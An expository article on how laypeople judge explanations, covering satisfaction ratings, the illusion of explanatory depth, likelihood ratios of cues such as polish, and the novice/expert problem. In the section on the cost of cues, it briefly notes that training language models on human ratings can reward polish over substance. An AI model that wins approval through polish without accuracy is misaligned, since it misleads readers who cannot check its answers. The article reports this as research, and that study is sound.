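# How laypeople judge the quality of explanations

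## What it means to judge an explanation, and how judgments are measured

An explanation answers a question about why something happened or how something works. People receive far more explanations than they can check. A doctor tells a patient why a drug causes dizziness, and an engineer tells a homeowner why a wall has cracked. The patient and the homeowner are laypeople, with no training in the subject, and checking the explanation often requires the knowledge they were asking for. Psychologists study which features of an explanation raise laypeople's opinion of it and which faults they notice.

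Philosophers have an older version of the problem, which Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls the novice/expert problem. He finds it in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. A scientist deciding how far to trust a colleague can compare the colleague's claims with her own beliefs about the subject. A novice has no such beliefs, or does not trust the ones he has, and must look for evidence elsewhere. Goldman compares him to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and has good eyesight.

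Novices may also fail to notice how little they know. *Why People Fail to Recognize Their Own Incompetence*, in Current Directions in Psychological Science, describes poor performers as "doubly cursed", because the skill they lack is the one they would need to see that their answers are wrong. The best-known evidence comes from experiments published in 1999, in which the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger tested college students on humor, logic and grammar and had them guess their scores. In some of the experiments, according to the University of Michigan's *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do*, students in the bottom quarter placed themselves around the 60th percentile but were actually around the 10th. Psychologists still debate the effect. The students were also judging their own answers, so the experiments are only indirect evidence of how people judge other people's explanations.

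### Truth, explanation, understanding and satisfaction

Ideally, an explanation is true, explains what it is meant to explain, makes sense to the person who hears it and satisfies them. An explanation can have some of these properties and lack others.

A set of claims can be true and well supported and still explain nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of a bird guidebook, which may describe a species accurately without explaining why it looks or behaves as it does. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gave a sharper example in response to Carl Hempel's influential theory. Hempel held that a scientific explanation is an argument whose premises are true and include at least one law of nature, and whose conclusion, the thing to be explained, follows from them. Salmon's argument meets these conditions: all males who regularly take birth control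 pills fail to get pregnant; John Jones is a male who regularly takes birth control pills; therefore John Jones fails to get pregnant. Yet the pills explain nothing, because a man's probability of pregnancy is zero with or without them. The direction of the inference also matters. One can calculate the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow is not the reason the pole is that tall.

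An account can also be false but have everything else an explanation needs. The ancient physician Galen attributed melancholy to black bile, and his diagnosis would explain the condition if black bile caused it. The philosopher Peter Lipton calls a hypothesis "likelier" when it is more probable, and "lovelier" when it would provide a better explanation if it were true. People often infer that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence best. Lipton writes that defending this habit requires showing that lovelier explanations are also likelier, and that people use loveliness to judge likeliness. Much of the psychology of explanation bears on these two points. If laypeople rely on loveliness and lovelier explanations are not more likely to be true, they will accept false explanations fairly often.

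Understanding an explanation is also separate from its truth and from believing it. A reader can fail to follow a true and complete explanation of general relativity, and a historian can understand why Ptolemy put the earth at the center of the universe without believing him. Comprehensibility is how easy the reader found the explanation to understand. It differs from understanding because a text can feel easy to someone who has misread it.

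Satisfaction is the feeling that a question has been answered well. Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, and that it comes partly from two ordinary biases, overconfidence and the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once one knows it. His historical examples include Galen, Ptolemy and the alchemists, who were confident in theories that turned out to be false. He grants that the feeling has also accompanied sound theories, and cites Darwin, who called the explanation by natural selection "so satisfactory". These cases show that people can be satisfied with false explanations, but not how often this happens, because they are not a random sample. Trout says that humans have had more counterfeit than genuine experiences of understanding, but he gives no count to support this.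 Estimating the frequency requires experiments that measure satisfaction.

### What researchers measure

The simplest measure is the satisfaction rating, a person's score for how good or satisfying an explanation is. Liquin and Lombrozo (2022), in *Motivated to learn*, showed American adults questions such as why some stars explode, with answers from a children's reference book. They then answered "How satisfying do you find the answer to this question?" on a seven-point scale.

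Some researchers add up answers to several items instead. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), a review of ways to test whether AI systems explain themselves well to their users, offers a satisfaction scale on which users rate how far they agree with seven statements, for instance that the explanation has sufficient detail or that it seems complete. One of the seven is that the user now knows how the system works, so the total combines users' satisfaction and their opinion of their own understanding. The review also contains a similarly worded checklist for outside researchers to judge the explanation itself. Results from the scale and the checklist can differ, and the review warns that users may report satisfaction when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed".

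In other experiments, people choose between two explanations. *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (Lombrozo, 2016) describes studies in which adults read about a patient's symptoms and picked the more satisfying explanation, either a single disease that would cause all of them or two separate diseases. Participants also had information about how common each disease was, so the researchers could compare their choices with the odds. This is an advantage over ratings, which usually can't be checked against such a standard. But a choice shows only which explanation a person prefers, and the person may think both are poor.

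Results from one kind of task do not always carry over to another. The Psychonomic Society's *The Progress of Understanding Explanations*, a commentary on a journal's special issue, contrasts two lines of work on simplicity. In one, children and adults who had to account for two effects tended to prefer one common cause to two separate ones. In the other, people who rated real answers from Reddit rated the more complex answers higher. The studies also differed in their materials and participants, so it is unclear whether the task explains the difference in results.

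People can also rate their own understanding, or how much an explanation has taught them. These ratings are easy to collect, but people tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

Researchers have to use a test to find out what someone has really understood. They may ask multiple-choice questions or have people reproduce the explanation from memory. *Measures for explainable AI* lists more demanding options. In a prediction task, people say what a system will do in new cases and why. In a "glitch detector" task, they look for mistakes that researchers have deliberately put in an explanation. Every test has a weakness. For example, someone can recite an explanation without understanding it, and the result of a prediction task depends on which cases the researcher picked.

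Liquin and Lombrozo compared satisfaction ratings with scores on tests of this kind. In one of their studies, 396 people each read one of 20 explanations from introductory textbooks, rated it and then answered four multiple-choice questions about it. People who scored higher were no more satisfied than people who scored lower, and they did not think they had learned more. People tended to be more satisfied if they believed they had learned something new and that it would be useful.

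The researchers acknowledge that four questions make a coarse test and that they did not measure what participants knew beforehand. In their next study, they therefore also asked 320 people to write down what they remembered of two explanations they had rated earlier, and a computer program scored how similar each version was to the original. This time satisfaction was linked to recall, but only weakly. When recall was one standard deviation better (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread), satisfaction was 0.12 standard deviations higher. People had rated the explanations they could not remember at all only about half a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than those they remembered. These results suggest that a satisfaction rating is a poor substitute for a test of understanding.

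A person can pass such a test even when the explanation is false. To test whether people can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, researchers show them a mixture of both and record which ones they accept. Studies of AI assistance often use this method, and researchers call it overreliance when a person accepts an AI system's wrong answer.

### Comparing conditions

Suppose a researcher wants to test whether jargon makes an explanation of the tides more satisfying. In a within-participant design, each person rates both a plain version and a version with jargon. This cancels out differences between generous and harsh raters, but people who see both versions may guess what the researcher is testing. In a between-participant design, one group rates the plain version and another rates the version with jargon. Participants can't compare the two versions, but the researcher needs more people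 to detect the same difference.

An effect size measures how large a difference is, not whether chance could have produced it. A common one is *d*, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. Liquin and Lombrozo found that people were less curious about a question after reading the answer, with a *d* of 0.48, or about half a standard deviation. They used the standard deviation of individual changes in curiosity, as researchers often do when the same people give both ratings, so a *d* of 0.48 between two separate groups would not mean quite the same thing.

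### Agreeing more and judging better

When people accept more answers, they may have become better judges or merely more agreeable. An invented example shows the difference. People see 100 correct answers and 100 incorrect ones, and accept 60 of the correct ones and 50 of the incorrect ones. A designer then adds a feature to every answer, such as a confident opening sentence, and acceptance rises by 15 percentage points for both kinds.

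| Invented example | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Difference | Judgments that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the feature | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 55% |
| With the feature | 75% | 65% | 10 points | 55% |

Discrimination is how well a person's judgments separate correct answers from incorrect ones, or good explanations from bad. In the table, it is the difference between the two acceptance rates, which the feature leaves at 10 points. The feature increases acceptance bias, a general tendency to accept answers whether or not they are correct. People make 15 more right judgments about the correct answers and 15 more wrong ones about the incorrect answers, so the total number of right judgments doesn't change.

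A more useful feature might raise acceptance of correct answers from 60% to 75% and lower acceptance of incorrect ones from 50% to 35%. Discrimination would rise to 40 points and the share of right judgments to 70%. A researcher who tested only correct answers could not tell this feature from the confident opening sentence, because the figures for correct answers are identical. Experiments on overreliance therefore have to include incorrect answers.

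The share of right judgments also depends on how many of the answers are correct. If 90 of every 100 answers were correct, the confident opening sentence would raise that share from 59% to 71%, although people would be no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A habit of accepting answers leads to few errors when the source is usually right, but to more when the source gets worse and the reader cannot tell.

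### When a higher rating is a mistake

If adding technical vocabulary, for example, raises an explanation's ratings, that alone does not prove that laypeople are easy to fool. The added words may contain information that helps the reader, or they may be evidence about the author. Goldman imagines a stranger in the street who states a sophisticated mathematical proposition. Whether we should accept it surely depends in part on whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old child. If people who know a subject use its vocabulary more often than people who do not, a reader who gives some credit for the vocabulary is responding to a diagnostic cue, meaning one that is more common in good explanations than in bad ones.

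Researchers can try to close this gap by adding only material that experts judge irrelevant. That helps, but the participants are not experts and may reasonably assume that every fact in an explanation is there for a reason. The wording of the question also matters, because people can call an explanation satisfying without claiming that it is true.

A stronger experiment has readers rate good and bad explanations, each with and without the feature, and tests whether the feature changes the gap between the good and bad ratings. If both ratings rise by the same amount, readers have become more generous but still distinguish good explanations from bad ones as well as before. If the ratings of bad explanations rise more, the feature has hidden a fault that readers would otherwise have noticed.

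## Why a surface feature can be evidence of quality, and when it stops being so

Suppose a homeowner asks two engineers why a wall has cracked, and one sends a clear, well-organized answer while the other rambles. The homeowner can't check either answer, but may have noticed that people who know a subject often explain it more clearly. The clear answer deserves more trust if clarity is more common among good explanations than among bad ones.

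### The diagnostic value of a cue

The diagnostic value of a cue is the probability that a good explanation has it, divided by the probability that a bad explanation has it. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, multiplies the reader's starting odds by this ratio:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × P(cue given good) / P(cue given bad)

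In an invented example, 80% of good explanations and 20% of bad ones are polished, meaning that they have a clear structure and correct, assured prose. Polish is therefore four times as common in good explanations as in bad ones. A reader who thinks an explanation is as likely to be good as bad starts with odds of 1 to 1, and seeing that it is polished raises the odds to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance that it is good. If only one explanation in five were good, the reader would start at 1 to 4, and the same polish would raise the odds only to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

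Now suppose that bad explanations become more polished, while good ones stay as they were. With even starting odds, the chances change as follows.

| Share of bad explanations with polish | Likelihood ratio of polish | Chance that a polished explanation is good | Chance that an unpolished explanation is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 40% | 2 | 67% | 25% |
| 60% | 1.3 | 57% | 33% |
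| 80% | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 95% | 0.8 | 46% | 80% |

Once 80% of bad explanations are polished, the same share as good ones, readers can't use polish to tell them apart. At 95%, polish is slight evidence that an explanation is bad, and rough prose is evidence that it is good. A reader who still relies on the old ratio will be 80% sure that each polished explanation is good, but only about half of them will be. Polished explanations look the same as before, so the reader can notice the change only by finding out later which explanations were good.

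### Why the cost of a cue matters

A cue remains a sign of quality only if something keeps it out of most bad explanations. Often it's the effort needed to produce the cue. Suppose an author will spend up to five hours on convincing readers. Someone who understands the subject needs one hour to write a clear account, and someone who doesn't needs ten. Only the first author will write one, so clarity is a sign of knowledge. If an editing service can then make either author's account clear in minutes, both will use it and clarity will no longer show which author understands the subject.

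A surface feature can be evidence of quality when good explainers can produce it with less effort than poor ones. If an elegant diagram takes either kind of explainer two hours, both will add one, and if it takes either of them eight hours, neither will. In both cases, the diagram doesn't help readers tell them apart. Language models let anyone produce polished prose with little effort, and training these models on human ratings can reward the polish itself.

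Goldman discusses a similar problem in debates between experts. Quick, smooth answers to objections are some evidence of knowledge, because the expert may have thought about the objections before. But a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanor is an especially poor guide where people pay well for it. Brewer's examples are the sophists of ancient Greece, who taught rhetoric for a fee, and legal systems in which each side hires its own expert witnesses.

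Some cues are easy to produce but risky to misuse. Anyone can sound confident, but a speaker who is confidently wrong may lose the trust of listeners who find out. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from others. Sperber later argued that speakers are honest largely because hearers are vigilant. If so, confidence should be a better cue among colleagues who check each other's work than in an explanation to a stranger who will never learn whether it was right.

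### Why explanations feel satisfying

Readers are more likely to notice that an explanation feels satisfying than to calculate likelihood ratios. Researchers disagree about how far to trust that feeling.

Liquin and Lombrozo compare satisfaction with an explanation to the pleasure of eating. People may most enjoy the foods that are most nutritious. Similarly, satisfaction might reward people for learning something useful, which Liquin and Lombrozo call aligned motivation. Alternatively, people's enjoyment of food may have little to do with nutrition, but still lead them to eat enough to get the nutrients they need. In the same way, satisfaction might keep people asking questions, whatever they learn from a particular answer, which Liquin and Lombrozo call brute motivation.

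Aligned motivation predicts that people will be more satisfied when they have learned more, or at least think they have. In a study of 184 adults, the strongest predictor of satisfaction was the belief that the answer contained something to learn. With the other ratings held constant, a one standard deviation increase in that belief was associated with a 0.31 standard deviation increase in satisfaction, compared with 0.09 for the impression that answering had required an expert. Because satisfaction had only a weak and unreliable link to what people had actually learned, Liquin and Lombrozo concluded that motivation is "imperfectly aligned", meaning that people get satisfaction from learning mainly through their fallible sense of having learned. In a further experiment, changing how much people thought they had learned changed their satisfaction, and the reverse was also true. People may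 therefore find an explanation informative partly because it is pleasant.

Trout is more pessimistic. He blames the sense of understanding partly on overconfidence and hindsight bias, and cites experiments on both. In one, people judged which causes of death were more frequent in the United States and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73% of the time. In another, people estimated the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later tried to recall their estimates. After three to six months, 84% showed hindsight bias, remembering their forecasts as better than they had been. Neither experiment was about explanations, and Trout assumes the findings carry over, saying there is no reason to think that answers to "why" questions are different.

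Trout's account predicts that people will feel they understand false explanations as readily as true ones, unless they already have an accurate theory of the subject. Liquin and Lombrozo's main studies don't test this directly, because they used explanations from reference books and textbooks and measured learning, not truth. Trout also suspects that the feeling makes people stop looking for alternatives. Liquin and Lombrozo found some evidence against this, since more satisfied people were no less curious about the original question and were more curious about related ones. The first result was also unexpected under aligned motivation, which predicts that a good answer will reduce curiosity about the question. Liquin and Lombrozo suggest that their explanations may not have been satisfying enough. They also measured curiosity with ratings, so people might still have stopped looking if the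 search had taken effort.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, start from what an ideal reasoner would do. Many psychologists and philosophers have listed qualities that people value in explanations, such as simplicity and the power to connect separate facts. Bayes' rule seems to leave no room for such a list, because it ranks explanations by one number, their probability given the evidence. Wojtowicz and DeDeo show that this number breaks down into parts that resemble the qualities on the list. In logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, and leaving out a constant that is the same for every explanation:

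log probability of the explanation = descriptiveness + co-explanation + prior considerations

Descriptiveness measures how well an explanation predicts each fact separately. Co-explanation measures how much better it predicts the facts together than its separate predictions would imply. Suppose a patient has a fever and a rash. Disease A causes both symptoms in half of its patients and neither in the rest. Disease B causes each symptom in half of its patients, independently of the other. The two diseases are equally descriptive, because each symptom has a probability of 50% under both. But the probability of having both symptoms is 50% under disease A and 25% under disease B. If the diseases are equally common, A is therefore twice as likely, entirely because of co-explanation. The prior considerations include simplicity and background knowledge, which a person can apply before seeing the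 facts of the case.

This account predicts that people who weigh the parts correctly will prefer the more probable explanation, and that people who weigh them badly will make characteristic mistakes. Wojtowicz and DeDeo's main example is the conspiracy theory, which links many facts and accounts for odd details that the official story leaves out, but needs more and more hidden arrangements to explain away contrary evidence. A believer may give too much weight to co-explanation and too little to simplicity. In support, they cite an experiment in which people who were led to see false patterns in neutral material, such as stock returns, became more inclined to believe conspiracy theories. The result fits the account, but the experiment didn't measure how people weigh the parts. Laypeople also often don't know how probable the facts would be under each explanation, and the person explaining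 may have chosen which facts to mention.

The accounts also differ on what happens when polish no longer indicates quality. If Liquin and Lombrozo are right, it will raise satisfaction as long as readers feel they are learning from it, as happened in the researchers' tests of irrelevant details from lower-level sciences. Trout would expect it to make readers more confident and end their search for a better explanation. On Wojtowicz and DeDeo's view, an ideal reader would stop giving credit for polish as its likelihood ratio fell, so if polish still had an effect, that would be a sign that the reader's weights were badly set.

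### Relying on other people's knowledge

People also judge the person who gives an explanation. The Psychonomic Society's *Towards Understanding Real World Explanation* points out that someone who knows little about a subject has to decide both how convincing an explanation seems and how far to trust its source. Nobody can master every subject, so people depend on specialists, which the psychologist Frank Keil calls the division of cognitive labor. This works only if people know whom to ask. Liquin and Lombrozo cite studies by Keil and others in which even children were good at working out which kind of expert to consult.

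Choosing between two experts who disagree is harder. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials and similar assessments, signs of bias, and track records. Novices usually cannot judge an argument directly, because they cannot tell whether its premises are true or how strongly those premises support the conclusion. They can still judge it indirectly. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more.

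Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that good rebuttals show familiarity with the issue and skill in argument, which an industry's paid advocate may also have. He expects well-prepared debaters to outshine real experts every time, unless the experts are also skilled debaters. He gives no figures for this, but his point doesn't require it to happen every time. Good rebuttals stop being evidence of expertise once experts and non-experts produce them equally often, because the likelihood ratio is then 1.

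Goldman uses the same arithmetic to show when a second opinion adds nothing. If one expert believes a claim, a second expert's agreement is further evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A guru's devoted follower agrees either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agreement adds nothing, however many such followers there are. The same holds for a follower who repeats only 40% of the guru's claims but is equally likely to repeat true and false ones. Levy objects that novices can't tell how independent experts are, because scientists constantly rely on each other's results and it takes knowledge of the field to see when they do so too much.

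Bias is often easier to spot. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit funding reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. An ordinary person today can't say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether there is one. A novice can therefore learn that someone repeatedly gave correct answers before other people could check them. Experts verified in this way can then vouch for others. Goldman admits that jurors rarely have such records. Levy accepts that all five kinds of evidence are useful, but thinks they mostly help people extend the trust they already have to new sources, so people who start out trusting the wrong sources will extend that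 trust too.

Sperber (2010), in *The Guru Effect*, argues that readers often judge an intellectual guru's writing profound because they have failed to grasp it. Because they trust the author, they assume that an obscure passage has a point, and may take its difficulty as a measure of its depth. Some deep work is hard to read, but obscurity is a poor cue if shallow work is often obscure too. If 90% of deep texts and 70% of shallow ones were obscure, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.3. Sperber argues that admiration can also grow within a group, as each admirer's respect gives the others another reason to look for depth. By Goldman's arithmetic, though, admirers who merely copy one another add no evidence. Sperber explains how this could happen but does not measure how often it does.

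### Experts' own illusions

A good track record shows that someone gets the right answers, but not that they can explain them. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) give an example in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*. In the 1690s, Isaac Newton correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. But he also explained in words why the answer was right, and that explanation would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem.

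Shiffrin and colleagues argue that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do, and describe nine overlapping forms of this illusion. One is the belief that a model that predicts well must also explain. Two others matter especially to laypeople. People who know that they don't fully understand something may assume that the best experts do, and people who receive an explanation may assume that it is complete and that its author understands it well. An overconfident expert can therefore pass on an illusion without intending to mislead. Their evidence is mainly examples, including a long discussion of how scientists misunderstand linear regression, a basic statistical method. The examples show that experts can have such illusions, but not how common they are.

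Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, objects to the word "illusion". He argues that every explanation leaves something out, and that this alone does not make it an illusion. He would reserve the term for cases such as scientists who ignore contrary evidence or don't realize how little their explanation covers. Shiffrin and colleagues disagree with him less than it seems, because they also say the illusion lies in believing that one understands more than one does. Still, Heck's narrower use is more helpful to someone choosing between experts, because a fault that all experts share cannot be used to identify the better ones.

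Heck recommends formal models, because they expose hidden assumptions and make precise predictions that can fail. He also recommends preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. This guards against hindsight bias, one of the biases that Trout blames for false understanding. Preregistration can also help laypeople, who can sometimes compare a recorded prediction with the result, as with Goldman's eclipse. But a correct prediction can come with a faulty explanation, as with Newton's dice.

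## Ratings of one's own understanding before and after explaining

Trying to write an explanation often shows people that they know less than they thought. Someone who uses a zipper every day may feel sure they know how it works, but be unable to write more than "the teeth lock together". In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied this effect in an experiment and named it the illusion of explanatory depth. Their participants judged only their own knowledge. But a homeowner who wrongly thinks he understands how walls carry weight may also think he can tell whether an engineer's explanation of a crack is right.

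### Rozenblit and Keil's procedure

*Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the experiment. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as can openers and zippers. Next, they wrote a detailed account of how four of the items worked, which had to link the steps in a causal chain. They then answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. After each of these steps, they re-rated their understanding on the same scale.

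People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain, and Rozenblit and Keil took the drop as a sign that the first ratings had been too high. Other researchers later used the averages from two of Rozenblit and Keil's studies to calculate a *d* of 0.49, or about half a standard deviation. According to Gaviria and Corredor, a study comparing two separate groups would need 64 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

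The drop has appeared many times since. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. Skeptophilia's blog post *The illusion of understanding* quotes Rozenblit and Keil as saying that the drop was smaller but still present when participants knew that a test was coming. This suggests that careless first ratings, given because people don't expect anyone to check them, are not the only cause.

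Candice Mills and Keil reported the illusion in children in 2004. Richardson and colleagues (2021) cite this work as evidence that children, like adults, don't notice how shallow their understanding of artifacts is until they have to explain step by step how the artifacts work. They add that both children and adults have some awareness of the difficulty. Both judge consistently how complex different artifacts are, and both know that people usually learn some things from others. A child can therefore know that a machine is complicated and still overestimate how much she knows about it.

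### Facts, procedures and stories

Rozenblit and Keil also tested whether people are as overconfident about other kinds of knowledge as they are about explanations. They asked about facts (such as the names of capital cities), procedures (such as how to cook pasta) and stories (such as the plots of films). Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) report in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* that the illusion was absent for procedures and much smaller for facts and stories.

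One plausible reason is that people can test some kinds of knowledge quickly. The name of a capital either comes to mind or it doesn't, and someone who has cooked pasta can run through the steps. Knowledge of a mechanism may be harder to test because a mechanism has several levels of detail. Someone who knows that a toilet's handle releases water from the tank has a correct answer at one level, and may not notice that they can't explain what makes the bowl empty or the tank stop filling.

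Later work supports the contrast for procedures but not for stories. In his doctoral thesis at the University of Waterloo, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding* (2024), Ethan Meyers found no illusion for common procedures but did find one for the plots of familiar films. So the illusion is not unique to explanations of how things work.

### Why people think they understand

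Rozenblit and Keil's first suggestion is that people may mistake what they can see of a device for something they know. With a bicycle in front of them, for example, people can work out much of how it moves as they look at it. In support, Rozenblit and Keil found that people initially rated their understanding higher for devices with more visible parts relative to hidden ones. But Zemla and Corral (2024) point out in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* that such devices also tend to have fewer parts, so people may really understand them better. Yet they also cite a study in which most people, including many experts, could not accurately draw or identify the position of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame, even though these parts are visible.

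People may also confuse what a device does with how it does it. Most people can use a television remote without knowing what happens inside. Everyday language adds to the confusion, because someone who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker probably wants to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works.

Zemla and Corral tested this idea with 329 students, who rated their understanding of 41 devices on a seven-point scale. One group saw a photograph of each device whole, and the other saw it with its parts exposed, for example a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 for whole devices and 4.22 for exposed ones. Exposing the parts lowered the ratings for every device except a spray bottle, which students rated about the same either way. The students had not explained anything, so thinking about the parts may be enough to lower a rating. But unfamiliar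 parts are also evidence that one doesn't understand the device, so it is reasonable to lower one's rating after seeing them.

To rule this out, Zemla and Corral removed the photographs from their next experiment, with 381 students. Before rating each device, one group judged a statement about a mechanism, such as whether scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. Another group judged a statement about a function, such as whether people use alarm clocks to wake up on time. None of the statements concerned the rated devices. Ratings averaged 4.84 after statements about mechanisms, 5.10 after statements about functions and 5.11 in a group that saw no statements. Because the last two averages were so similar, people may think about function by default. But judging mechanisms lowered ratings by only about a quarter of a point, and those questions were harder, which might have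 shaken students' confidence in general.

Confusing function with mechanism can't be the whole cause, because Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, which have no function. The drop in ratings seemed somewhat larger for devices, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and Rozenblit and Keil called the confusion a small factor. They also showed participants a sample explanation of a mechanism before the first rating, so participants should have known which kind of understanding to rate.

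A related proposal is that abstract thinking causes the illusion. Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and Zemla reported in 2010 that the illusion was smaller when they asked people how well they understood how the parts of a ballpoint pen enable it to work, instead of how the pen works. In another experiment, they had people explain either why they did everyday things, such as getting dressed, to make them think abstractly, or how they did them, to make them think concretely. This changed the size of the illusion but not the first ratings, so the difference must have come from the ratings people gave after explaining. That doesn't fit the proposal well, since abstract thinking is supposed to make people overconfident at the start. Körner and colleagues studied power, which some psychologists expect to make people think more abstractly. Power made people more overconfident in general, but had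 only a small effect on the illusion.

None of these accounts easily explains why the illusion varies with a person's background. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday matters such as how WiFi works. Perhaps people base their ratings on what they feel they ought to know. In earlier experiments, Gaviria and Corredor had found a larger illusion for topics that people considered more desirable to understand. When they tested this again with 255 students and events from the students' national history, they found no direct effect of desirability. Making some students memorize patterns and syllables while they rated their understanding had no direct effect either. Students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion, but this finding came from an exploratory analysis and needs a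 separate test.

### What the drop measures

The standard interpretation is that people who try to explain how a zipper works discover gaps in their knowledge and lower their rating of their own understanding. The drop could also have other causes.

One possible reason ratings drop after people explain is regression to the mean. Every rating contains some chance error, and someone who gives an unusually high rating has probably erred upward, so their next rating will tend to be lower. Shiffrin and colleagues attribute part of the Dunning–Kruger effect to regression, although researchers disagree about how much. That effect is especially prone to regression because researchers sort people by their test scores. Regression is less likely to explain the average drop in an experiment on explaining, because people with unusually low first ratings tend to move up, which offsets the downward movement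 of the others. The exception is when researchers chose people or items because their first ratings were high.

People may also rate their understanding lower the second time, perhaps out of caution or because they guess what the researchers expect. The results for procedures suggest this isn't the full explanation, since a general habit would lower those ratings too. A more direct test compares people who explain with people who do something else between the two ratings. In an experiment on political policies, described below, ratings fell slightly among people who gave reasons for their opinions and further among people who explained how the policies worked. Both groups rated their understanding twice, so a habit of giving lower second ratings can't explain the difference between them.

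Meyers and colleagues raised a more serious problem in 2023. In an experiment with 240 people, explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. In Meyers's thesis, which covers six preregistered experiments, people said they understood speedometers less well after trying to explain helicopters or zippers. Trying to explain a zipper can't reveal what someone doesn't know about speedometers, so it must also lower ratings in some other way.

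Meyers proposes that a failed explanation has two effects. It makes people notice gaps in their knowledge of the thing they tried to explain, and for a while it also makes them feel less knowledgeable about most other things. If the effects simply add up, the drop for an explained item has three parts:

drop = gaps noticed + general loss of confidence + effect of rating twice

The drop in ratings for an item that people did not explain contains only the last two parts. Researchers can therefore subtract it from the drop for an explained item to estimate how much of that drop comes from noticing gaps in understanding. To separate the last two parts, they also need a group that rates everything twice and explains nothing. If, for example, ratings fell by 0.8 points for zippers, which people explained, and by 0.5 points for speedometers, which they didn't, only 0.3 points would come from gaps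 they noticed in their understanding of zippers. A researcher who asked only about zippers would attribute all 0.8 points to those gaps.

A general loss of confidence would also explain why Zemla and Corral's students rated their understanding of devices lower after hard questions about unrelated mechanisms. Zemla and Corral acknowledge this possibility, but they have some evidence that it isn't the complete explanation. Devices whose ratings fell more in the experiment with photographs also tended to have larger drops in the one with statements (a modest correlation of 0.32). A purely general loss of confidence wouldn't explain why the same devices were affected in both experiments.

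Meyers also had ChatGPT score the quality of people's explanations and compared these scores with their ratings. Ratings fell further when people's first rating had been higher than the quality of their explanation justified. This held only for the items they had explained, as one would expect if people were noticing real gaps. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the drop and the apparent overestimate are both calculated from the first rating. A first rating that is too high by chance makes both larger, which produces some correlation even if the person noticed nothing.

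Another of Meyers's results is harder to fit into either account. The illusion disappeared when he added common procedures to the design he had used in two earlier experiments. Asking about other items doesn't change what people know about zippers, so the size of the drop in ratings must depend partly on what else is in the experiment. The second rating is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, since a locksmith who writes badly may underrate her understanding after writing an explanation.

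### From understanding to political opinions

People who overestimate how well they understand public policies may hold stronger opinions than their knowledge supports. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) predicted in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* that explaining a policy would lower people's ratings of how well they understood it and make their opinions more moderate.

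In their first experiment, 198 Americans rated their understanding of six policies, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, and then explained how two of them worked. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Judging by the reported standard errors, the drop was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, about half the size of the one Rozenblit and Keil found.

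Fernbach and colleagues measured extremity as the distance of a person's opinion from the middle of the scale. Strong support and strong opposition both scored 3, and neutrality scored 0. Among the 87 people who gave their opinions both before and after explaining, extremity fell from 1.41 to 1.28. These people might have felt obliged to moderate their opinions after a poor explanation, so the other 111 gave theirs only afterward. Their extremity averaged 1.19, also lower than the first group's initial 1.41.

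The next experiment, with 112 people in the analysis, compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for one's opinion of it. Explaining lowered both people's rated understanding and the extremity of their opinions. Listing reasons lowered rated understanding slightly, mainly because of people who could not think of any, and did not change how extreme their opinions were. In a final experiment, participants could donate a 20-cent bonus to a group that campaigned on the issue. Among people who started with the strongest opinions, those who explained the policy were less likely to donate than those who listed reasons.

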